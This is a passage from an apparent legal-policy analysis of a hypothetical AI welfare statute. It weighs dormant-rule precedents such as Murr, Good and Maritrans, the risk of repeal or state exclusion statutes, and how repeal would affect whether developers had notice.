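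American courts have been fairly tolerant of dormant rules. The restriction on the Murr family's lots had no effect for almost 20 years, and 17 years passed between the Endangered Species Act and the listing of the rabbit on Good's land. The hypothetical statute also requires a review every two years, which would keep it from being forgotten. But a series of negative findings might persuade AI developers that Stage 3 duties would never take effect, just as the 1981 study persuaded the shipping industry that double hulls would never be required. The government could answer that the Coast Guard withdrew its proposal, while the statute would still be in force. The panel could reduce this risk by stating in each report that its finding covers only the systems it examined, and by describing the evidence that would change that finding.

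The last objection is that an early welfare statute might lead its opponents to repeal it or pass an exclusion statute. Four states passed exclusion statutes without a welfare statute to provoke them, so waiting does not prevent a backlash. Congress could also address one of the opponents' main concerns. The Regulatory Review reports that the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI." The hypothetical statute keeps AI systems as property and could add that owners remain liable for the harm their systems cause.

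Repeal would still weaken the government's argument that developers had notice. Suppose Congress repealed the statute in 2029 and passed a new one in 2033. Most of the models that developers had trained with notice of the first statute would be obsolete by then. Developers would have trained the replacements after the repeal, and they could argue, as Maritrans did, that the government had considered the idea and abandoned it. If the statute's supporters expect to lose the next election, they may therefore do better to wait than to pass a law that their opponents will repeal.
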